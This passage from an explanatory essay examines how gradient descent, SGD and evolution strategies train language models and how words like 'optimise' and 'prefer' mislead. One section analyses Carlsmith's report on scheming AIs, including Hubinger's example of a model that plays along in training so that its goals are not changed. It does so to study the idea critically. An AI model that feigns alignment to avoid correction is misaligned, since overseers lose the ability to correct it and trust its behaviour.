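The four mutations from the earlier example can serve as the copies. Their rewards are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, so Z is 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The weighted average of the noise is (0.89, 0.45), which is exactly the direction of the gradient (2, 1). The procedure keeps none of the copies, and the bad ones contribute as much as the good ones. It is more like measuring a slope by trial than survival of the fittest, although it does generate and score real candidates.

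Four copies are enough for two parameters, but larger models don't need proportionally more. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 copies to update all the parameters of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared evolution strategies with two gradient-based forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a policy-gradient method that takes the average reward from a group of answers to the same question. With the same number of training evaluations on an arithmetic task called Countdown, evolution strategies improved on the original models by 36.4% on average, compared with 17.9% for PPO and about 21% for GRPO.

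Other researchers found a smaller difference or the opposite one. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies on two small models and four mathematical tasks. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by four points or less. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, and evolution strategies came out ahead on all four when given 300 iterations. Countdown is the task that all three works share:

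| Work | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 14.4% | 0.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.1% (100 iterations), 78.6% (300) | 74.5% |

Abdi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement with the 2025 results may come from differences in the GRPO implementation, the settings or the evaluation. The scores therefore don't establish that either method is generally better, but they show that 30 noisy copies can be enough to improve a model with billions of parameters.

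Evolution strategies and GRPO differ far more in how they change the parameters than in their scores. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 iterations of evolution strategies for each. After the first task, evolution strategies had moved the parameters 87.3 from the original model, and GRPO had moved them 1.0. The two movements were nearly at right angles. GRPO left about 88% of the parameters almost unchanged, compared with fewer than 4% for evolution strategies.

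Their explanation is a random walk. Suppose the rewards carried no information at all. Each update would then change every parameter by a random amount with variance α²/N. After T updates of d parameters, the squared distance from the start would be about

$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

Hoy and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00075 and 30 copies. For 4 billion parameters and 100 updates, the formula gives a distance of about 87, almost exactly what they measured. A random walk with four times as many steps should go twice as far, and after all four tasks the distance was 173. So the model moved about as far as pure noise would have taken it. Some of the movement was useful, since accuracy on Countdown rose from 20.5% to 75.1%, but that part made up very little of the total distance.

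The noise did little harm to the trained task because most directions in such a large parameter space hardly affect it. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the parameters of the two trained models, accuracy didn't collapse at any proportion. Other abilities were more vulnerable. On a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues found a clearer decline in one of their models, whose score on an older task kept falling after its Countdown score had levelled off, to about 10% below its best.

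Qiu and colleagues reported a difference in the other direction. They rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length. With a weak penalty for departing from the original model, or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, whereas evolution strategies did not, even without a penalty. Their explanation is that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of parameter settings, and that a setting which exploits a flaw in the reward usually has worse neighbours. They say there is still no direct evidence for their wider account, in which noise in the parameters smooths out a jagged reward. The update formula does show that noise of a finite size makes the method follow the slope of the average reward over nearby models, which can differ from the slope at the current one.

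### Which inferences carry over to SGD

An inference from evolution to SGD is safest when it relies only on the average effect of small changes. Both processes tend to increase a trait if slightly more of it immediately raises the score. While the changes are tiny, neither process responds to a much better design that lies beyond a region of lower scores. Both also tend to produce side effects along with useful changes, like the French arithmetic that improved along with the English.

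Inferences about useless traits are less reliable. Mutation keeps altering parts of the genome that have no effect on fitness, so an unused ability can decay by chance over many generations. Plain SGD does not change a parameter whose gradient is zero on every training example. An unused ability may still disappear when updates that improve other abilities disturb it, but this has a different cause and may not happen at the same rate.

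The number of generations evolution needed to reach a result is also a poor guide to how many gradient steps it would take. The expected progress from a mutation depends on its size, the strictness of selection and the number of parameters, while a gradient step uses the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter at once. SGD might quickly find an improvement that blind mutation failed to find in a million generations.

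We also can't predict from the shared average direction which of several equally good solutions a run will reach. Hoy and colleagues used two methods to optimise the same reward and got similar accuracy, but the resulting changes differed about ninetyfold in length and affected other abilities differently. Predictions about the finished model therefore require evidence about the noise, step size and starting point of the method that trained it.

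Evolutionary arguments that depend on a population apply to training only when it also involves a population. A single network trained on a fixed loss has no counterpart to rival types that keep each other in balance, or to lineages that split into species. There may be a counterpart when engineers train many models against each other, because each model's score then depends on the other models.

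## Search, optimisation and the suggestion of foresight

"Search" and "optimisation" don't imply a population, so gradient descent's lack of rival models is no objection to using them. Their drawback is that in everyday use they suggest foresight. People who search usually know what they are looking for, and people who optimise a factory usually have a better factory in mind. Both words also have technical meanings that don't suggest foresight, and a writer can begin an argument about training with a technical meaning and end it with the everyday one.

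### Wide and narrow search

In the wide sense, a search is any process that moves through a space of possibilities. Gradient descent qualifies, since each step leads to another point in the space of parameter settings. A random walk qualifies too, although it favours no direction.

In the narrow sense, a search evaluates candidates and returns the best one. An example is scoring 41 points on a line and keeping the one with the lowest score. A Connect Four program also searches in this sense when it works through possible sequences of moves before it plays.

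Gradient descent doesn't guarantee ending at the lowest-loss point, even among the points on its own path. In the two-valley example, two steps at the large learning rate left the loss higher than at the start. A narrow search over the same three points would have returned the middle one, which had the lowest loss.

Engineers often put a narrow search around gradient descent, for example by using random restarts, or by saving copies of the model during a run and keeping the one that does best on separate data. In *Deliberation Everywhere*, Sourbut lists searches over random seeds and training settings as cases where alternatives really are compared. "Training searches for the best model" is literally true of these outer procedures, but they choose only among the models the runs produced.

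### Three uses of "optimisation"

An optimisation *problem* consists of a function to minimise or maximise and a set of permitted values. An optimisation *procedure* is something a computer runs on such a problem. The online essay *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* uses this sense when it defines "mechanistic optimisation" as implementing an optimisation algorithm. An optimal *result* is one that no permitted value can improve on. For example, "minimise f" is a problem, running gradient descent on f is a procedure, and "f is minimal" is a claim about a result.

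The sentence "this network is optimised to predict the next word" could mean that engineers chose a loss that penalises bad predictions, that they ran AdamW on that loss, or that they ended up with a network that no other network of its size could beat. This ambiguity makes the following argument sound better than it is: engineers train a network to minimise its prediction error, so the network minimises that error, so it will have any internal mechanism that would reduce the error further. Each step sounds like a restatement of the one before, but the argument starts from what the engineers wanted and ends with a claim that they got the best possible network.

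The gap is visible even in a program of a few lines. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* computes the square root of two by gradient descent on

$$f(x) = (x^2 - 2)^2$$

The program starts with an estimate of 1, uses a learning rate of 0.001, and stops when the slope is almost zero. Flint writes that the initial estimate can be any number whatsoever. But f has two minima, at 1.414 and −1.414, and its slope is also zero at x = 0. Working through the updates gives different results for different starting values:

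| Initial estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 |
| 0 | Stops at once at 0, where f is 4 |
| −1 | −1.414 |
| 20 | Jumps to −11.84, then settles at −1.414 |
| 23 | The estimates grow until the program fails |

The problem and the procedure are the same in every row. When the program starts at 0, it runs exactly as written and returns the worst value between the two minima. When it starts at −1, the result minimises f but isn't the positive square root the user wanted.

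For some functions, one can infer from the procedure that the result is a minimum. Flint's general discussion of gradient descent assumes a convex function, on which every flat point is a global minimum, so a run with suitable step sizes will reach one. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the claim that it is minimal needs other evidence, such as a squared error of zero, which is the lowest possible value.

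### Trying, predicting and reacting

Raymond Douglas's essay *Optimisation*, which prompted Sourbut's remark about competing steps, distinguishes two ways in which something can come to be good at achieving an outcome. In predictive optimisation, predictions about how to achieve the outcome guide its behaviour, as when a hacker breaks into a secure system. In selective optimisation, a process has selected the behaviour because it achieves the outcome, as when bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics. Douglas classes gradient descent on Atari games as selective and a tree search in Connect Four as predictive. The game-playing program AlphaZero, which trains a policy on games it plays out itself, is a mixture.

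Douglas thinks people are too quick to see prediction. They may then assume that a selected behaviour is intended, or that it will carry over sensibly to new situations. They may also underestimate how much computation went into the behaviour, because they don't see anyone calculating.

This warning is useful, but gradient descent is an awkward example of selection, both because it lacks variants and because the slope is itself a small prediction. At x = 0.5 in the two-valley example, the slope implies that a step of 0.06 will lower the loss by 0.072, and the loss actually falls by 0.073. The prediction is accurate only for short steps. With a learning rate of 0.5, the slope at x = 1.1 implies a fall of 0.75, but the loss rises by 0.35. Neither calculation forecasts where the run will end, which predictive optimisation would require.

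Sourbut's account of decisions fits gradient descent better. It divides a decision into proposing options, promoting some over others, and acting on the outcome. A process that considers several options is "properly deliberative". One that produces a single option and acts on it is a "reaction", as when a Venus flytrap snaps shut or a thermostat turns on the heating. A gradient step is a reaction because the computer calculates one update and applies it. Steps that use momentum or second derivatives are reactions too, although a version of gradient descent that tests several step sizes adds a little deliberation. The reactions, repeated many times, form a controller that pushes towards lower loss.

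Natural selection, by contrast, is one of Sourbut's standard examples of proper deliberation, because it tries out variants and promotes the fitter ones. The name is odd for a process in which nobody thinks, but it separates comparing alternatives from looking ahead. A process can do either without the other:

| Process | Compares alternatives? | Predicts beyond the next step? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | No | No |
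| Natural selection | Yes | No |
| A gun that aims where a moving target will be | No | Yes |
| Tree search in Connect Four | Yes | Yes |

Comparing alternatives doesn't make a process more effective. Sourbut attributes the power of gradient descent to the quality of its single proposal, whereas natural selection compares many proposals that are nearly random. Even gradient descent's proposal could be better, because the steepest direction is guaranteed to be the best one only on a surface with the same slope everywhere. On other surfaces, a steep slope can send a training run away from the low-loss region it eventually reaches, so it takes a longer route.

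In reinforcement learning, the answer depends on which part of the system we ask about. Sourbut counts a policy that scores each action in a fixed list as deliberative in a very basic way. An Atari-playing network of this kind compares the possible joystick moves, but the later update to its weights is a reaction. The trained model may also do much more than the process that trained it. One reader of Douglas's essay suggested that when the environment varies too much for fixed habits to work, something that predicts may be the easiest thing for a selective process to produce. So the lack of foresight in gradient descent is not evidence that the resulting model can't plan.

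Calling training selective is also a weak guide to how a model will behave in new situations. Douglas says selective optimisation creates things that generalise "pretty poorly". But Alexander and colleagues found that gradient descent generalised well in wide models where Guess & Check, which is much closer to selection, did badly. If both processes are selective, the label can't explain the difference.

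### Optimisation as a tendency to end up somewhere

Flint defines an optimizing system by where it goes rather than by how it chooses its steps. It is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way.

Under Flint's definition, a ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Billiard balls in motion are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A growing tree is an optimising system because it still tends to grow to full size after losing a branch, although its final shape changes. Flint rejects the demand that the tree must "intend" to reach this size, and suggests that people make such demands because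 they project their picture of their own minds onto the world.

Gradient descent on the square root of two passes the test within limits. If someone replaces the estimate mid-run with another moderate positive number, later steps still bring it to 1.414. The two-valley example also passes, but only if the target set includes the bottoms of both valleys. A run that has settled at 0.96 returns there if someone moves the parameter to 0.2, but goes to −1.04 if someone moves it to −0.2. If −1.04 is the only target, the basin no longer includes anything to the right of the ridge.

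So gradient descent can be an optimizing system in Flint's sense even when it ends at a loss a hundred times the minimum. For a large network, the tree is probably the best comparison. Scrambling some of the weights halfway through training would change the final weights, but the remaining steps would usually bring the loss down again. The target set is something like "models of this size with fairly low loss", and we need evidence from actual runs to say how low.

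Flint's other measures do distinguish gradient descent from a rolling ball. One is duality, or how clearly the part that optimises can be separated from the part it changes. In a training run, the code optimises and the parameters change, whereas a tree has no such division. Another is retargetability, or how easily a tiny change can give the system a new target. Deleting the minus sign from the update formula would make the same program increase the loss, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place. Training may look purposeful partly because it is so easy to retarget, although the purpose is that of the person editing the code.

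A drawback of this broad definition is that it includes systems that merely settle into a stable state. The wiki article *Defining optimization* points out that most attempts to define optimisation include all such systems, while people care about optimisation because it seems unusual or impressive. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. He doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be.

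Under Sourbut's account, gradient descent isn't a proper deliberator, because each step has only one proposal. It is still an optimizing system under Flint's account when its runs reliably end in some small region. The two accounts don't contradict each other, and neither implies that gradient descent foresees that region.

### What SGD "notices" and "prefers"

An author who knows that SGD has no foresight can still suggest it through verbs. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether advanced AI systems will perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, and calls such systems schemers. He gives a subjective probability of about 25% that training a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level system with the standard methods of the time would produce a schemer. He writes that SGD "notices" the benefits of a change, "wants" to make it, "prefers" one change to another,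 and may "find a way" to the kind of model it favours.

Carlsmith doesn't mean this literally, and he explains the main verbs. SGD "notices" a benefit if the gradients reflect it. According to *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a part of the same report, the change SGD "prefers" is the one it will in fact make. Mechanically, this is roughly the direction in which reward rises most steeply.

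He applies the translation to an example from Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher. A model wants to collect gold coins within the current episode, meaning the period whose results training pushes it to care about, and it understands that it is in training. One simple change, dropping the time limit, would make it want gold coins over all time. It would then have a reason to earn high reward now, so that training would not change its goal and it could collect coins freely later. If dropping the limit raises reward, one might conclude that SGD will drop it.

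Carlsmith objects that SGD can't "hop" from one goal to the other. It can make the change only through tiny adjustments to the weights, each of which has to raise reward. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose an episode lasts one day, and a single parameter sets how many days ahead the model cares about:

| Effect of a slightly longer horizon | Reward at 1 day | At 1.1 days | With no limit | What a gradient step does |
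|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Leaves the horizon alone |
| The model wastes effort on the future | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Shortens the horizon |
| The model plays along a little more | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 | Lengthens the horizon |

Dropping the limit would raise reward by the same amount in all three cases, but the step depends only on the difference between the rewards at 1 day and 1.1 days.

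Carlsmith gives reasons to take the unfavourable rows seriously. A slightly longer horizon might not lead to scheming if developers would still control the model when that horizon ended. Until a model starts to seek reward as a means to its long-term goals, caring about the future tends to reduce its reward, because it spends effort on results that don't affect the reward. A real network also may not store its goal in one adjustable place. Carlsmith asks whether some tiny change to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family could make him devoted to the far future. It seems that a small enough change could not.

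He still doesn't rule the transition out. People once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve through small improvements, and SGD may work as well as it does because spaces with very many dimensions contain gradual routes that nobody would have guessed. The objection is also weaker if some scheming is already present. If one of a model's many drives is a long-term one that already leads it to play along and get a little more reward, SGD can strengthen that drive gradually, because each small increase raises the reward.

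### When the shorthand fails

One defence of these verbs is that experts know what they stand for, and "SGD notices" is shorter than "the gradient at the current parameters has a component in the direction of". Carlsmith's work supports this defence. He often puts the verbs in quotation marks, says what they mean, and uses that meaning to raise a serious objection to one of the main routes to scheming.

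Alex Turner, an AI researcher, is more worried about suggestive terminology. He quotes an old complaint that naming parts of a program by their purpose, though useful in ordinary programming, was a major source of simple-minded work in AI, where programmers used names like "understand" and "goal". In the comments on *Dreams of AI Alignment*, Turner's essay on the subject, readers disagreed about Cotra's use of "reward". One thought that without the word it would be harder to justify her focus on particular long-term goals that a trained system might have. Another replied that she was reasonably careful and had discussed what "maximize reward" might mean. They were debating the right question, which is whether a conclusion still holds when someone replaces the word with its definition.

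Carlsmith's verbs pass this test when they describe a small change to the current model. "SGD prefers to lengthen the horizon a little" becomes a claim about a slope, which researchers could in principle measure. The verbs do worse when their object is a whole finished model. "SGD prefers schemers" can't mean that the gradient points towards schemers in general, because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes at one point. If it means only that SGD will produce schemers, it can't also be a reason to expect them. It could mean that most training runs end in schemers wherever they start, but that claim about many runs needs its own evidence.

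The word "nearest" causes a similar problem. Carlsmith worries that so many goals would motivate scheming that one of them is likely to be close to whatever goal the model has. He compares this to a house with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. He doesn't think the argument is decisive, since training will already have pointed the model towards other goals. But the comparison uses distance, whereas he defined nearness by what SGD will do, which depends on slope. Distance and slope can favour different minima even with a single parameter. From x = 0.05 in the two-valley example, the closest minimum is 0.91 away on the right, but the slope leads to the one 1.09 away on the left.

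Carlsmith also describes SGD as having a limited budget of "work", so that it "wants" to change the model's goals as little as possible and save its effort for other improvements. Plain gradient descent has no such budget, since a large change in one parameter doesn't limit how far the others can move. Some training methods cap the total length of each step, so the parameters share a limited amount of movement, but movement unused in one step doesn't carry over to later ones.

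The phrase "find a way" most needs translating. A person who wants something will go around an obstacle, and will accept a setback now for a larger gain later. SGD can "find a way" only if there is a route from the current weights along which reward keeps rising, apart from the effects of noise and large steps. Even then, SGD may leave the route because it follows the steepest direction. Suppose a model has learned to pursue round gold objects, but only coins earn reward. A longer horizon could raise reward by leading the model to play along, collecting only coins now in order to get other round gold objects later. But learning to tell coins from other round objects might raise reward more steeply. Once the model collects only coins, playing along may no longer earn any extra reward, in which case there is no longer a slope towards a longer horizon.

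Carlsmith discusses an example much like this competition between changes. But when he sets the problem of small steps aside for the sake of argument, he describes SGD as "actively searching" for goals that would motivate scheming, and adds, "So no surprise if SGD finds what it's looking for." In literal terms, this means that SGD will reach such a goal if the steepest path from the current weights leads to one, but he had set aside the question of whether it does.

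## Low loss: which solutions supervised training reaches

In supervised training, where each example comes with the right answer, large networks often end with a training loss close to zero, although following the steepest path doesn't guarantee this. Theory explains part of this success, under conditions that real training only partly meets. But a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, so we also need to ask which one a run will reach.

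### What theory guarantees

The most general guarantee is only that the slope becomes small. The standard argument, which Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, take as their starting point, splits the effect of a step into two parts. Moving downhill lowers the loss in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, and the curvature of the loss surface can take some of that gain back. If the curvature never exceeds C in any direction, then

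$$L(w_{\text{new}}) \le L(w_{\text{old}}) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{\eta C}{2}\right)\|\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})\|^2$$

With a learning rate of 1/C, each step lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2C. A loss that can't go below zero can't keep falling by large amounts, so the gradient must eventually become small. For example, if the loss starts at 2 and C is 100, at least one of the first million points on the path has a gradient no longer than 0.02.

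The loss can be high at a stationary point, where the gradient is exactly zero, as it is at the bottom of the right-hand valley in the two-valley example. The argument also assumes a smooth loss, a known limit on its curvature, and gradients from the full data. With sampled batches and a fixed learning rate, the parameters move towards an optimum and then bounce around near it, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). This is one reason to reduce the learning rate late in a run.

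Another result deals with saddle points. The model y = abx multiplies its input by two parameters in turn, like a network with two layers of one unit each. If the only training example is x = 1 and y = 1, and the penalty is half the squared error, the loss is

$$L(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$$

The slope of the loss is b(ab − 1) with respect to a and a(ab − 1) with respect to b. Both slopes are zero at a = b = 0, where the loss is 0.5. From there the loss falls if a and b both increase or both decrease, and rises if one increases while the other decreases, so the point is a saddle.

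Gradient descent can converge to this saddle, but only if it starts exactly on the line a = −b. From (0.5, −0.5), for example, every step shrinks both parameters by the same proportion, and the run ends at (0, 0). From (0.5, −0.499), with a learning rate of 0.1, the run passes close to the saddle, so the loss is still 0.496 after 50 steps. By step 100 it is below 0.0001.

Jason Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that this is typical of strict saddles, which are stationary points where the surface curves downwards in at least one direction. If the loss is smooth, the learning rate is below 1/C and the starting point is random, gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle. The theorem doesn't limit how long a run can stay near one. In the example, starting a thousand times closer to the line adds about 72 steps. The theorem also doesn't rule out convergence to a local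 minimum with a high loss.

For very wide networks, researchers have proved that training can reach almost zero loss. Suppose the penalty is the squared error, and e is the list of the model's errors on the training examples. A small step changes the errors approximately as follows:

$$e_{\text{new}} \approx (I - \eta K)\, e_{\text{old}}$$

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Each entry of K measures how similarly two examples' predictions respond to changes in the parameters. If K has a value of 1 for each of two examples with itself and 0.5 for the two with each other, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks every combination of errors by at least 5%. The errors therefore go to zero if K stays roughly the same.

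Width keeps K steady. If a million weights each affect an output with a slope of 0.001, moving every weight by 0.001 changes the output by 1. A wide network can therefore fit the data while each weight hardly moves, so the slopes hardly change. The proofs assume a network that is very wide relative to the number of examples, suitably scaled random starting weights, small steps, and training inputs that differ enough from each other.

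Practical networks often do well without meeting these conditions. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* notes that minimising a general network's loss is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Yet simple gradient methods often reach zero or nearly zero training loss, even on data with random labels. Whether they do depends on the architecture, the starting weights and other choices. For a language model, even the best possible loss is above zero, because the same words can be followed by different words.

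### A loss with no lowest point

Some losses have no minimum. Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the penalty for one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score for the right class minus the score for the wrong one. This penalty is positive even when the classification is correct, and it falls as m grows.

Peleg and Hein (2024) point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that once a common type of network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the weights of any layer by ever larger numbers drives the loss towards zero without changing any classification. *When Optimization is Suboptimal*, a summary of theoretical work led by Suriya Gunasekar, describes the optimum in such cases as lying at the bottom of an infinitely long downward slope.

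A small classifier shows what gradient descent does on such a slope. It gives each point a score of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and calls the point positive if the score is above zero. The positive training examples are (3, 0) and (1, 1), and the negative ones are (−3, 0) and (−1, −1). With both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 1, training goes roughly like this:

| Steps | Weights | Length | Angle | Loss |
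|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.25) | 1.0 | 14° | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | (4.0, 2.9) | 5.0 | 36° | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | (7.5, 6.3) | 9.8 | 40° | 0.0000005 |

The classifier labels all four points correctly after one step, but its weights keep growing and turning. They approach an angle of 45°, the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example. That distance is 1.21 after the first step and 1.41 in the limit. The direction changes because the penalty for (3, 0) fades faster than the penalty for (1, 1), which is closer to the boundary. Late in training, (1, 1) therefore dominates the gradient.

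Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent has this limit whenever a straight boundary can separate the classes. Only the direction of the weights converges, since their size keeps growing. Convergence can be slow. In the example, the weights are still about 5° from the limit after a million steps, so the direction a run ends with depends on when it is stopped.

### Which of many minima

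The loss ½(ab − 1)² does have minima, but they form a curve, because every pair with ab = 1 fits the training example perfectly. The starting point determines where on this curve a run ends. Subtracting the square of the new b from the square of the new a gives

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (a^2 - b^2)\big(1 - \eta^2(ab - 1)^2\big)$$

With a small learning rate, the last factor is very close to 1, so a² − b² hardly changes during training. A run from (2, 0.1) starts with a difference of 3.99 and ends near (2.06, 0.49). A run from (0.1, 0.2) starts with a difference of −0.03 and ends near (0.99, 1.01).

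Both solutions have zero loss and make the same prediction for every input, but they differ in sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. At a minimum of this loss, the sharpness is a² + b², which is about 4.46 for the unbalanced solution and 2.00 for the balanced one. The rule from the ELLIIT slides limits the sharpness to 2 divided by the learning rate, so the unbalanced solution becomes unstable at learning rates above about 0.45, and the balanced one above about 1.

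Researchers call a tendency to reach some equally good solutions rather than others an implicit bias. For a linear model with squared error, training with small enough steps ends at the zero-loss solution nearest to the start. That is why the straight line in the earlier example ended at a = 2.2 and b = 0.6. For deep networks, the solution that training reaches depends on how the layers combine the parameters. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) criticises the existing theorems for treating one kind of network at a time. Many of these theorems also assume that the loss goes to zero, so they describe which solution a successful run reaches without showing that the run will succeed.

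### The edge of stability

Larger learning rates do more than speed up the same path. If the learning rate is 0.5, a run from (2, 0.1) can't settle at the unbalanced solution, whose sharpness of 4.46 is above the limit of 4. It does this instead:

| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.90 | 0.349 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.05 | 0.424 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.81 | 0.069 |
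| 4 | 1.53 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.64 | below 0.0001 |

The value of b jumps back and forth across the curve of solutions, and the loss rises twice before it falls. The factor in the equation for a² − b² is now well below 1, so every large error makes the parameters more balanced. This lowers the sharpness to about 2.9, where the run can settle. The run ends at a different zero-loss solution because of its learning rate, although the computer never measured any solution's sharpness.

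Something similar happens in real networks. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that gradient descent on the full data typically works at what they called the edge of stability. The sharpness tends to rise early in training until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, and then stays near that value. The loss then goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), Cohen and colleagues found this across different architectures, datasets and loss functions.

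The threshold comes from the effect of each gradient descent step on a small displacement. If the curvature in some direction is λ, each step multiplies a displacement in that direction by 1 − ηλ. At a curvature of 2/η, this factor is −1, so the parameters swing from side to side by the same amount each time. Above it, the swings grow. On a simple bowl-shaped surface they would grow forever, but the curvature of a network's loss changes from place to place. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes the usual explanation, self-stabilisation, in which the swings cause a slow drift towards parameters with lower sharpness. The equation for a² − b² describes a simple case of this drift. Unlike the two-parameter model, a real network may keep returning to the threshold, because ordinary descent tends to raise the sharpness again.

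At the edge of stability, each step is no longer guaranteed to lower the loss. *Edge Flow* (2026) notes that this makes the overall path hard to analyse even on surfaces without separate valleys, and offers a continuous-time model that reproduces the spikes in the loss and the swings in sharpness. *The Road Taken* (2026) describes related behaviour in Adam and several other methods, which deviate systematically from the thresholds predicted by earlier theory. With SGD, as Song and colleagues point out, the sharpness stays below 2/η, so the limit for full-batch gradient descent does not hold exactly in ordinary training.

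These results complicate the idea that training selects for low loss. A large learning rate makes some perfect solutions unreachable because of their curvature, and two runs that differ only in learning rate can reach different solutions with the same loss.

### Where the gradient points and where training goes

The direction of the gradient can also be a poor guide to where a run is heading. In a network that sorts inputs into k classes, the loss surface usually curves steeply in about k directions and is much flatter in the others. During SGD, the gradient lies almost entirely within the subspace formed by those steep directions, called the dominant subspace, which can wrongly suggest that most of the learning happens there.

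Song and colleagues tested this on three small networks, which classified handwritten digits, photographs and the sentiment of sentences. They trained each network normally until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the dominant subspace. From that point, they continued training in two separate runs, one using only the part of each update inside the dominant subspace and the other using only the part outside it.

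The updates inside the dominant subspace stopped lowering the loss, and over a long run the loss slowly rose. The small part of each update outside that subspace lowered the loss as well as ordinary SGD did. Near-complete learning does not explain why the dominant updates stopped helping, since the photograph classifier was right on only about 53% of its training images at the switch.

Song and colleagues explain the result with the loss ½(1000x² + y²), which is shaped like a long valley with steep sides. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slope is 10 for x and 0.5 for y, so almost all of the gradient points across the valley. But x adds only 0.05 to the loss, while y adds 0.125, which moving in the x direction alone can't remove. The noise in SGD also keeps knocking x away from zero, which keeps the slope in that direction steep. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradients from the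 full data, the gradient almost immediately stopped pointing mainly into the dominant subspace, although the two methods followed nearly the same path.

Claims about what training "pushes for" at a given moment are risky even if someone has measured the gradient, because most of the gradient may correct for noise in recent steps while a small, steady component produces the lasting change in the model.

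### Volume or path?

If training can reach many solutions, it may tend to end in the most common kind. Guess & Check samples random networks and keeps those that fit the training data. Over many runs, some ways of labelling new data will turn up far more often than others, because they correspond to a larger volume of parameter settings. According to the volume hypothesis, trained networks generalise well mainly because good solutions take up much more of parameter space than bad ones. Alternatively, gradient descent may reach unusually good solutions because of the path it takes.

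In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two distributions directly. They trained a network a million times, from different random starts, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Training used 10,000 images, and each run stopped once the network had classified them all correctly. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images and treated each of the roughly 10^30 possible patterns of labels as a different function.

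Sampling networks at random until one fits 10,000 images would be impossible, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the random draws with a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width. SGD and random sampling had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total for each method. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling.

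This is strong evidence that the volume of a function can predict how often SGD reaches it, at least on an easy task with plenty of data, but it doesn't show that SGD works by sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the noise in SGD would produce something like random sampling if it were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions, but batch noise has a structure that depends on the data. The comparison also doesn't capture differences that don't show up on the 100 test images.

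Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by applying Guess & Check to real networks, drawing every weight at random between −1 and 1. Guessing takes so much computation that they used only two classes and at most 32 training images, for networks with over 10,000 parameters. A network of this kind can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the networks found by guessing generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

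That conclusion depends on comparing networks with a similar loss. Scaling up a network's weights can lower its loss, so Chiang and colleagues first put the weights on a common scale and then grouped the networks by loss. They say in their slides that SGD would do "much much better" without the grouping, because Guess & Check mostly finds networks with a higher loss. The grouping shows that networks of equal loss perform similarly, but it also excludes any advantage gradient descent might have from reaching a lower loss.

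Another problem, found by Peleg and Hein, is that Chiang and colleagues started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. A network with such large weights has a very low loss as soon as it gets the training images right, so the gradients almost vanish and training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the large starting weights, average accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess & Check. With a standard, smaller scale, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess & Check didn't improve.

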